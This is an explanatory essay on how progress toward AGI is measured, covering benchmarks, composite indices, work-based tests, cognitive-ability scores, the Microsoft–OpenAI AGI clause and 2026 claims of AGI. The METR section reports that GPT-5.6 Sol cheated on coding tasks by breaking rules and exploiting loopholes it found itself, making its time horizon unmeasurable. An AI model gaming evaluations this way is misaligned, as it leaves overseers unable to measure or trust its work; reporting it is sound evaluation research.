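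Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of about 2,500 specialist questions, appeared in January 2025, and the leading models scored below 10%. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 37.5%. The starting scores were low partly because the organisers had tried each question on leading models and rejected those the models could answer. Scores on such a test can rise quickly at first, since a new model can do better just by having different weaknesses from the models used to filter the questions.

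Harder questions kept benchmarks useful for comparing models but made them less like a test of general intelligence. Hardly anyone can solve a Tier 4 problem, so a system's success or failure on one doesn't show whether it can do what ordinary people do.

### The case for flawed benchmarks

A benchmark can give misleading scores and still rank systems correctly. Suppose 6.5% of the answers in its answer key are wrong, and models get no credit on those questions. A model that would score 90% with a correct key will score about 84%, and one that would score 80% will score about 75%.

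The evidence on shortcuts supports the defence that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when scores are inflated. The three models that Gururangan and colleagues retested ranked in the same order on the hard questions as on the full set, for both SNLI and MultiNLI. Zhang and colleagues found that models with inflated scores could still solve many new problems. A developer choosing between a model that scores 40% and one that scores 90% can usually trust such a benchmark to identify the better model.

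The defence is weaker when the scores are close or when contamination affects some models much more than others, as it did with ERNIE. It also doesn't support claims that a model has reached human level. Showing that one model is better than another requires the errors to affect both about equally, but showing that a model has matched people also requires an accurate human score and questions that measure the same ability in the model and in people.

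### Composite scores without a human threshold

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, is an average designed only for the first kind of comparison. It combines results from dozens of benchmarks, although few models have taken them all. A simple average would be unfair, because a model that took only easy tests would look better than one that took only hard ones. The index instead estimates the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together:

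$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores.

Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 0 and a hard one has a difficulty of 3, with $\alpha_b$ = 1 for both. An older model with a capability of 2 would score 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A newer model with a capability of 4 would score 98% and 73%. If the older model took only the easy test and the newer one took only the hard test, their raw scores would be 88% and 73%, and the older model would seem better. The index can avoid this mistake if enough other models have taken both tests to show how much harder the hard test is.

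The same method deals with saturation. When models reach the ceiling of one benchmark, Epoch AI can add a harder one and link the two using the results of models that have taken both. The scale therefore has no ceiling. Its units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, and Epoch AI set them by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. No point on the scale represents an average person or AGI, so the index doesn't need a human baseline.

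Composite scores have survived because they are used to support this more modest claim. They still depend on the underlying benchmarks, though leaked questions from one test distort the score less when it combines dozens of tests. The formula also gives each model a single capability value, so two models with very different strengths can receive the same one. This makes the index a reasonable way to track how fast models are improving overall, but it can't show which human tasks they still fail.

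## Measures of work and of cognitive profile, 2018–2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index has no human baseline. To compare AI systems with people, researchers have used samples of paid work and cognitive profiles, which score a system separately on each of several human mental abilities. OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote AGI into a contract, so deciding whether it had arrived had commercial consequences.

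OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. An advantage of testing systems on work rather than exams is that someone wanted the results enough to pay for them. But "most economically valuable work" is as open-ended as "most cognitive tasks", so any test still covers only a sample.

### GDPval

OpenAI's own sample, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US gross domestic product. Among the jobs in those sectors that people do mostly on a computer, these pay the most in total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks, which involve documents such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. The average task would take an expert about seven hours.

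For the main results, other experts in each occupation compared a model's work with a professional's on 220 of the tasks, without being told which was which. Some could probably guess, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons.

Patwardhan and colleagues describe this as approaching parity, but parity would be somewhat above 50%, because ties count in the model's favour. If two equally good professionals tied 10% of the time, each would win 45% of comparisons and score 55%. The graders also judged appearance as well as correctness. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, and GPT-5 on following instructions and calculating accurately. Appearance matters in real work, but improving it can raise the score without any improvement in reasoning.

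Each task comes with a full description of what the client wants. Employees often have to find that out for themselves, and the models did worse when the researchers supplied less context. Telling GPT-5 to check its files carefully before submitting them raised its win rate by five percentage points.

### The Remote Labor Index

The *Remote Labor Index*, released the same month, gave a very different result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, mostly through the job site Upwork, along with the original instructions and files. The 240 projects include animated videos, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. They took the freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, and the median price was $200.

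Evaluators compared each AI system's work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good. The best system, an AI agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. GPT-5 managed 1.7%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. One typical failure was an eight-second video where the project called for eight minutes.

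Within eight months, the best score had risen to 15.8%, achieved by Anthropic's Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Part of the increase may come from a better set-up. The newer models had over 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts until it approved them or the budget ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, three times the usual amount, because it costs more to run.

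### Why the two benchmarks disagree

In October 2025, GDPval suggested that AI was close to matching experts, while a benchmark of freelance projects suggested that it could do almost nothing a client would accept. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* attributes the difference partly to the instructions. GDPval's instructions are detailed, while the freelance projects use the less complete descriptions found in real commissions.

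The kind of work probably matters at least as much. Language models are good at writing and coding, and many GDPval tasks produce a document. The Remote Labor Index has far more video, audio and 3D design. It also leaves out some work that models might do well, such as back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it on their website.

The freelance projects are also longer, but length doesn't seem to explain the low scores. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long people took to complete them, models did no worse on the longer ones.

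Neither percentage is an estimate of how much human work AI can take over. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect AI to become more useful in practice as scores on both benchmarks rise, but think the tasks are too self-contained for high scores to mean that AI could do whole jobs. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people or on unwritten knowledge. The Remote Labor Index excludes tutoring, project management and anything else that needs a client or a team. A system could therefore score 100% on both and fall short of the charter's definition.

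These benchmarks also share some weaknesses of older ones. OpenAI published the 220 GDPval tasks on which it reports scores, so later models may have been trained on them. The Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private, so models are less likely to have been trained on those, but outsiders can't check them.

Human judges are slow and expensive, and replacing them has not worked well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to agree with people about four earlier models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges still do badly. The automated judge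 ranked the AI models correctly, so it can help compare them, but it can't measure how close they are to human performance.

### Andrew Ng's work trial

The AI researcher Andrew Ng proposed the Turing-AGI test in January 2026 to avoid relying on a fixed set of tasks. A judge designs several days of work for either a machine or a skilled professional. Whichever is being tested uses a computer with internet access and ordinary office software. The judge might train the worker to answer calls at a call centre, then have it do so and give it feedback as it works. The machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional.

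Ng's proposal keeps the best feature of Turing's game, the freedom to ask for anything, without requiring the machine to pretend to be human. Developers can't prepare for the job because they don't know it in advance. A machine that forgot each day's training would soon fail. But, as with the Turing test, results from different judges are hard to compare, and passing one trial shows only that the machine could do that job.

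### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a task a model can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of over 100 coding tasks that take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often the model completes each one and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

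Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the model's chance of success falls each time $t$ doubles. The time horizon, $h$, is the value of $t$ at which the model has a 50% chance of success.

This unit is easier to understand than a percentage on an exam, and the scale has no fixed top. But the tasks have a maximum length, and estimating a horizon beyond it requires extrapolating the curve. Suppose a model completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of 16-hour tasks. A curve through those two points reaches 50% at about 50 hours. If the model had completed 65% of the 16-hour tasks instead, the horizon would have tripled to about 150 hours.

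The estimates are imprecise even well inside the range. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a plausible range from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it could not obtain a reliable figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model tested with the same software. Cheating means breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole to get credit. R&D World gives the three results METR obtained by handling the cheating attempts in three different ways.

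| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| Count as success | over 270 hours |

The last figure is nearly seven working weeks, although each task takes at most about a day. Leaving the attempts out did not solve the problem, because it removed data from several of the longest tasks, which provide the most information about where the curve should cross 50%. The range is therefore very wide, with an upper end of more than five years of full-time work.

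Each way of counting makes a different assumption about how the model would have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure may underrate the model, because it assumes the model could not have completed the task within the rules, but counting it as success assumes the opposite and may overrate the model by far more. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capability.

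Gaming had previously come mostly from developers or from training, but here the model found the loopholes itself during the test. OpenAI had given METR access to the model's unedited reasoning, so METR could look for them there. OpenAI's communications and legal team also had to approve METR's report before publication, so even this outside test depended on the developer's cooperation.

Time horizons may also mean little outside software. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, success doesn't fall as human time rises, so there is no downward curve from which to estimate a horizon. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they still struggle with jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. An 11-hour horizon for coding therefore doesn't mean that a model can do 11-hour jobs in other fields.

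### Levels instead of a single threshold

A work benchmark can show that a system fails without showing which ability it lacks. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and her colleagues published in 2023, moved towards a fuller description by grading performance and generality separately. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, and a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th. The level above these is "superhuman".

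A system can have any of these grades in one narrow field or across a wide range of tasks. The scheme classed Deep Blue as a virtuoso but narrow system, for its chess, and ChatGPT as general but only emerging. Under the scheme, a model can be general, as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claimed, without matching people. But Morris and colleagues did not supply the set of tasks needed to assign the grades, so two people could use the scheme and disagree about a system's level.

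### A score for ten mental abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did specify the tasks. Dan Hendrycks, who had also led the work on MMLU, and his colleagues defined AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory to specify what that involves. Psychologists developed the theory by analysing which human test scores tend to rise and fall together. It divides intelligence into broad abilities, and each of those into narrower ones.

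Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and gave each up to 10 points, so the maximum of 100 means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
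| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 had done well on MMLU and the bar exam, which mostly test the knowledge in the first row. The most striking result is that both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. A tester might check this ability by asking for an address mentioned earlier in the day, or for the ending of a story from yesterday.

Developers can work around this weakness in memory by putting a long record of earlier work into the prompt. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and give no credit for them, because they are expensive and fail when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. This rule is reasonable for measuring which abilities a system has, but less clearly right for judging which tasks it can do, since a person with a poor memory can also compensate by keeping a good diary.

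### What the total hides

The score is again an average, so strengths can make up for weaknesses. A system with a perfect score on nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and warn that such a system would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile with the total.

In "A Definition of AGI", a system can total 100 only by scoring the full 10 points on each of ten abilities, so at 100 no strength can hide a weakness. Lower totals are harder to interpret because they depend on how the researchers divided the abilities, and the researchers accept that other weights would be reasonable. Three of the ten abilities concern memory. If they were combined into one, scored at their average, and the resulting eight abilities were weighted equally, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65. The geometric mean of its original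 ten scores would be zero, because one of them is zero.

A score of 100 also requires abilities that have little to do with most ideas of AGI. Some of the points for speed depend on reaction times and on how many circles a system can draw with a mouse in 20 seconds, so a machine could do every intellectual task as well as a person and still miss 100 because it moves a mouse slowly. French's objection to the Turing test also applies, since some of the tasks measure resemblance to people more than intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, so many well-educated adults might not reach it either.

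Contamination is less of a danger than with a fixed benchmark, because the definition describes kinds of task and gives examples, and testers can write new questions or use the best tests available. But the result depends more on the tester. The researchers expect different people to arrive at different scores, and readers have to judge whether a particular grader was reasonable.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that using a human theory fixes the range of abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones a system lacks after seeing its results. But the definition doesn't specify whether a system may rely on a person to prompt it at each step, and it requires a wide range of abilities without requiring that they transfer to unfamiliar conditions. The ten abilities also come from patterns in people's scores, and machines may not show the same patterns.

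The idea of testing AI this way is older than the definition. *AI Evaluation* (2014) discussed the same theory and observed that its broad abilities roughly match the chapters of an AI textbook, such as reasoning, learning and perception. It also pointed out that a test of an ability, unlike a test of a task, does not clearly define what the system must do.

Google DeepMind took up the approach in March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose co-authors included Morris and Shane Legg, used research in psychology and neuroscience to set out a framework for comparing the cognitive abilities of AI systems with those of humans. Many of the necessary tests did not yet exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced the framework and a public competition to create them.

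### AGI as a contract term

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI because their partnership gave Microsoft exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI arrived. OpenAI would gain from ending those rights, and according to TechRadar, it alone could originally decide when AGI had arrived.

The two companies also reportedly considered a financial definition, under which AGI would be an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Accountants could check whether a system met this definition, unlike the others, but its construct validity is very poor. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. Profit also depends on competitors. If a rival sold an equally good system more cheaply, OpenAI's profits could fall below the threshold even though its own system had not changed.

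In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). A panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its verdict would still depend on what its members decided to examine, as it does for the interrogators in Turing's test.

The new agreement also made the panel's verdict on AGI less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any post-AGI models. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or 2030, whichever came first, according to the text quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. In February 2026 the companies said the contract's definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. They amended the agreement again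 on 27 April, and OpenAI (2026) said the new terms would make the partnership simpler and more predictable.

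## Was the standard for AGI changed unfairly?

A panel of experts asked to verify AGI would first have to choose a standard, and people in the field accuse one another of changing it. Some say critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. Others say the people announcing AGI have lowered it to fit the systems they already have.

### The AI effect

Complaints about a rising standard are older than the term "artificial general intelligence". Turing wrote in 1948 that people have little temptation to see intelligence in something if they can explain and predict its behaviour, so two people could disagree about the same machine because one of them had worked out its rules. In *Machines Who Think* (1979), a history of AI, Pamela McCorduck described how critics met each success, such as a program that played good checkers, by saying that it wasn't thinking. The same year, Hofstadter popularised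 a shorter version of the complaint, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler later complained that Hofstadter had misquoted him, and that he had actually said *intelligence* is whatever machines haven't done yet.

According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, Hofstadter thinks people dismiss a skill as mechanical once a machine has it, so that humanity stays special. The article also quotes a friend of the writer who thinks most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman.

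The friend may well be right about 1995, but a first impression of a system includes guesses about what else it can do. Someone who saw a program draft a good will for a client in 1995 would probably have assumed it could remember the client the next day. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on matching networks and now co-leads Google's Gemini programme, describes a similar change of mind in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026). Seven years ago he would probably have called today's models AGI, but he now sees that they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

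Turing's explanation fits ELIZA better than it fits large language models. ELIZA's rules could be described in a short article, and people were right to think less of the program after reading them. Nobody can explain a large language model that way, so learning its rules can't be why some people deny that it is intelligent.

The charge of unfairness is most convincing when a critic demands something new after a machine has passed a test. Learning from experience is an old demand, since Turing discussed learning machines at length in 1950. Demanding breakthroughs is harder to justify, because hardly any people make them.

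### The argument that AGI is already here

In February 2026, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a Nature comment that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing test experiments at the same university.) Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made a similar claim in 2023.

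Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the university, explains that Chen and colleagues began by removing requirements that people don't meet either. Nobody is perfect or able to do every cognitive task, so they don't require that of a machine. They also don't require it to work like a brain or surpass people. Models confidently state falsehoods, but people have false memories. Models have no bodies, but the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people didn't think him less intelligent for it.

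Chen and colleagues then sorted the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third should not be required, since few people reach it. Chen writes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

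Comparing a model with one person is fairer than comparing it with, say, the estimated expert level on MMLU, which probably no single person could match. But comparing only what each can already do leaves out the ability to learn, which is a large part of what makes people general. Someone who can't speak Finnish or keep accounts can usually learn to, while GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the 2025 assessment by Hendrycks and colleagues.

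A defender of the comment could answer that people with severe amnesia can't store new memories either, and few would deny that they are intelligent. This is a good reason to call the models intelligent but a weaker reason to call them AGI, because someone with severe amnesia could not do most jobs unaided, and most definitions of AGI require a system to match people across most tasks. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post about the comment, objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two were the same.

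### The charge that the bar was lowered

The critics Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in Nature and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones. They cite Legg and Hutter, who in 2007 defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They say that others later weakened the term, as commercial incentives grew, to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

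The history supports only part of this. The earliest known definition of AGI, in Gubrud's 1997 paper, was already economic: it described AGI as able to replace people in industrial and military jobs. It is also a better guide to how high the standard once was than Legg and Hutter's definition, which gives a scale without marking a human level on it. Current systems fall short of Gubrud's definition. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, produced acceptable work on only 15.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Anyone who calls such a system AGI is therefore using a lower standard than Gubrud's.

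This is compatible with the AI effect. Researchers seem to have stopped treating a conversation test as evidence of intelligence, while others seem to have loosened the definition of AGI.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that tests are easy to game. Their example, Eugene Goostman, is a weak one against Chen and colleagues, because GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than real people were in a much better experiment. Their stronger point is that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or on synthetic data that closely resemble them.

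People who doubt that general intelligence has arrived take the economic evidence as further support. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. But that forecast depends on how quickly companies adopt AI and how well they use it, as well as on what it can do. Chen and colleagues regard profitability and efficiency as possible results of general intelligence rather than part of its definition.

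Their last argument is that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In one experiment, people and language models rated the reliability of various news sources, and their final ratings often matched. When the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to become less confident or withhold a verdict, while the models still gave confident ones. This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement. But the experimenters found it by observing confidence and reasons as well as ratings, and these are all behaviour. The result is therefore a better argument for more thorough behavioural tests than for abandoning them.

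### Definitions that come apart

Some of the disagreement may not involve anyone changing their standard. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, compares AGI to a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. While AI was far from all of them, people could talk about AGI without saying which idea they meant. Today's systems meet some definitions but not others.

Machines' abilities are very uneven, or "jagged", so they could meet one definition of AGI years before another. Toner lists claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people thought it was still a decade or more away. She would replace the term with specific milestones, such as AI that can do all AI research without people, or AI that no longer needs humans to supply its energy and chips.

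On this view, two people who seemed to share a standard for AGI may never have done so. To show that someone changed their standard, a critic needs to know that person's earlier one, and a few people did write theirs down.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the winner's chosen charity will receive the money. *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules for a trial:

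1. Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours per interview. That makes 24 hours of interviews. All four players may invent a life story.
2. Each judge decides whether each player is a human or a machine. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human.
3. Each judge also ranks the four players from least to most human. The computer's median rank must equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the people.

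These rules are much stricter than those of the Loebner Prize, but chance still plays a large part. Suppose the judges can't tell the computer from the people, so they rank all four at random and call only the lowest-ranked player a machine. The computer would then have a 9/16 chance (about 56%) of passing a trial. Each session has at least three trials, and the published rules don't explain how to combine them. If three trials were independent, the computer would have a 92% chance of passing at least one, but only an 18% chance of passing all three.

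A three-member committee will have to settle such details. Kurzweil and Kapor each fill one place, and those two members choose the third. The two men can also change the rules, but only if they both agree that the rules are unfair, impractical, inconsistent, or contrary to Turing's intention.

Kurzweil did not claim victory when the organisers of the 2014 contest announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. Instead, he published a transcript showing how badly it did, and he expected a long period of dubious claims. Language models have since performed much better, but not under the bet's conditions. The longest games lasted 15 minutes in San Diego and 100 minutes in Finland. In September 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave an 85% chance that a machine would pass in time.

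### Metaculus's two definitions

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, also has questions on when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will appear. Both questions predate ChatGPT, and each requires a single system to meet four conditions.

| Kind of test | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind needed for Loebner's $25,000 prize | A two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and sound |
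| Questions | 90% on a robust version of the Winograd schemas | 90% average on MMLU, and at least 75% in every subject |
| Mathematics or programming | A score at the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | 90% of interview-level problems from APPS, a programming benchmark |
| A different kind of task | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from instructions, using robotic parts |

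Different systems have met, or come close to meeting, several of these conditions. RoBERTa scored above 90% on the original Winograd schemas, though not on the harder WinoGrande. GPT-4 scored 95% on SAT mathematics in 2023, and Gemini Ultra averaged 90.0% on MMLU later that year. GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute Turing test in 2025. These results don't satisfy either question, because a single system has to meet all the conditions. The model car task also requires physical skill, which some definitions of AGI leave out.

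A long Turing test is still hard for machines to pass. In September 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the first machine to pass a long, informed, adversarial version was April 2029.

The wording has caused problems that nobody foresaw. Developers train models on web text, which contains plenty of SAT material, so a model could be excellent at mathematics and still fail the condition about training data. The requirement to pass every MMLU subject is also a problem in virology, where experts found faults in 57 of 100 questions. A perfect virologist who lost the mark on half of those faulty questions would score about 71% and fail, while a model that had memorised the official answers would pass. Committing to a standard in advance stops people from changing it unfairly, but it can also stop them from correcting mistakes like these.

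### The declarations around GPT-6 Astra

Most of the people who announced AGI in 2026 didn't commit to a standard. Jensen Huang of Nvidia came closest, in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman several months before Astra's release. R&D World reports that Huang said AGI had already arrived, but he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. Around the same time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described himself as "70 to 80% there".

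Brockman was more confident when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, saying "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was giving his personal opinion, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) notes that the company itself didn't call the model AGI. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly described AGI as, at best, "an irrelevant marketing term" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

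Huang repeated his claim in a post on 6 September. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were on the way, according to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026).

Both men's companies stood to gain from the claim. Nvidia sells processors for AI, and OpenAI had indicated in July that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*. These interests are a reason to ask for evidence, though they don't make the men wrong. Their best-known critic, Gary Marcus, also has a stake in the answer, because he has argued for years that language models won't lead to AGI.

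One way to check the claim is to use the definition in OpenAI's charter, under which AGI must outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* sets Astra's results beside this definition. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a process with several steps. Without human scores on the same tasks, we can't tell whether Astra outperforms people, but it failed a large share of the office work it attempted.

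The AGI Society adds that people should not credit one system with what another has done. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it.

Marcus replied to Huang that declaring AGI without defining it muddies the debate, as Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) reports. He judged Astra against ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had published before its release. They had agreed that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Diario TI reports that Marcus thought Astra might manage one or two.

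Marcus published this list in advance, so nobody can accuse him of inventing it to exclude Astra. But the tasks include writing Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays and making Nobel-calibre discoveries. Almost no individual could do eight of the ten, so a system could match an ordinary person at everything and still fail. Chen and colleagues objected to this kind of demand.

### From AGI to superintelligence

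Later in 2026, Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, assessed a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do with a computer. He noted that this definition leaves out the physical world, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs. Even so, he judged the model only "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

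By November, some industry leaders had moved on to a larger claim. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He thought models now lacked practical know-how and chances to experiment more than they lacked intelligence.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to settle since 1859. Two days later Elon Musk declared that "unequivocal super intelligence has arrived" (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026), but he didn't say which model he meant.

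The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Superintelligence usually means exceeding people at nearly everything, so pointing to one ordinary skill that machines lack is a fair objection to Musk's claim. It would be a weaker objection to a claim of AGI, at least under definitions that cover only cognitive tasks. Lake and colleagues had already made LeCun's point about practice in 2016, about the game Frostbite.
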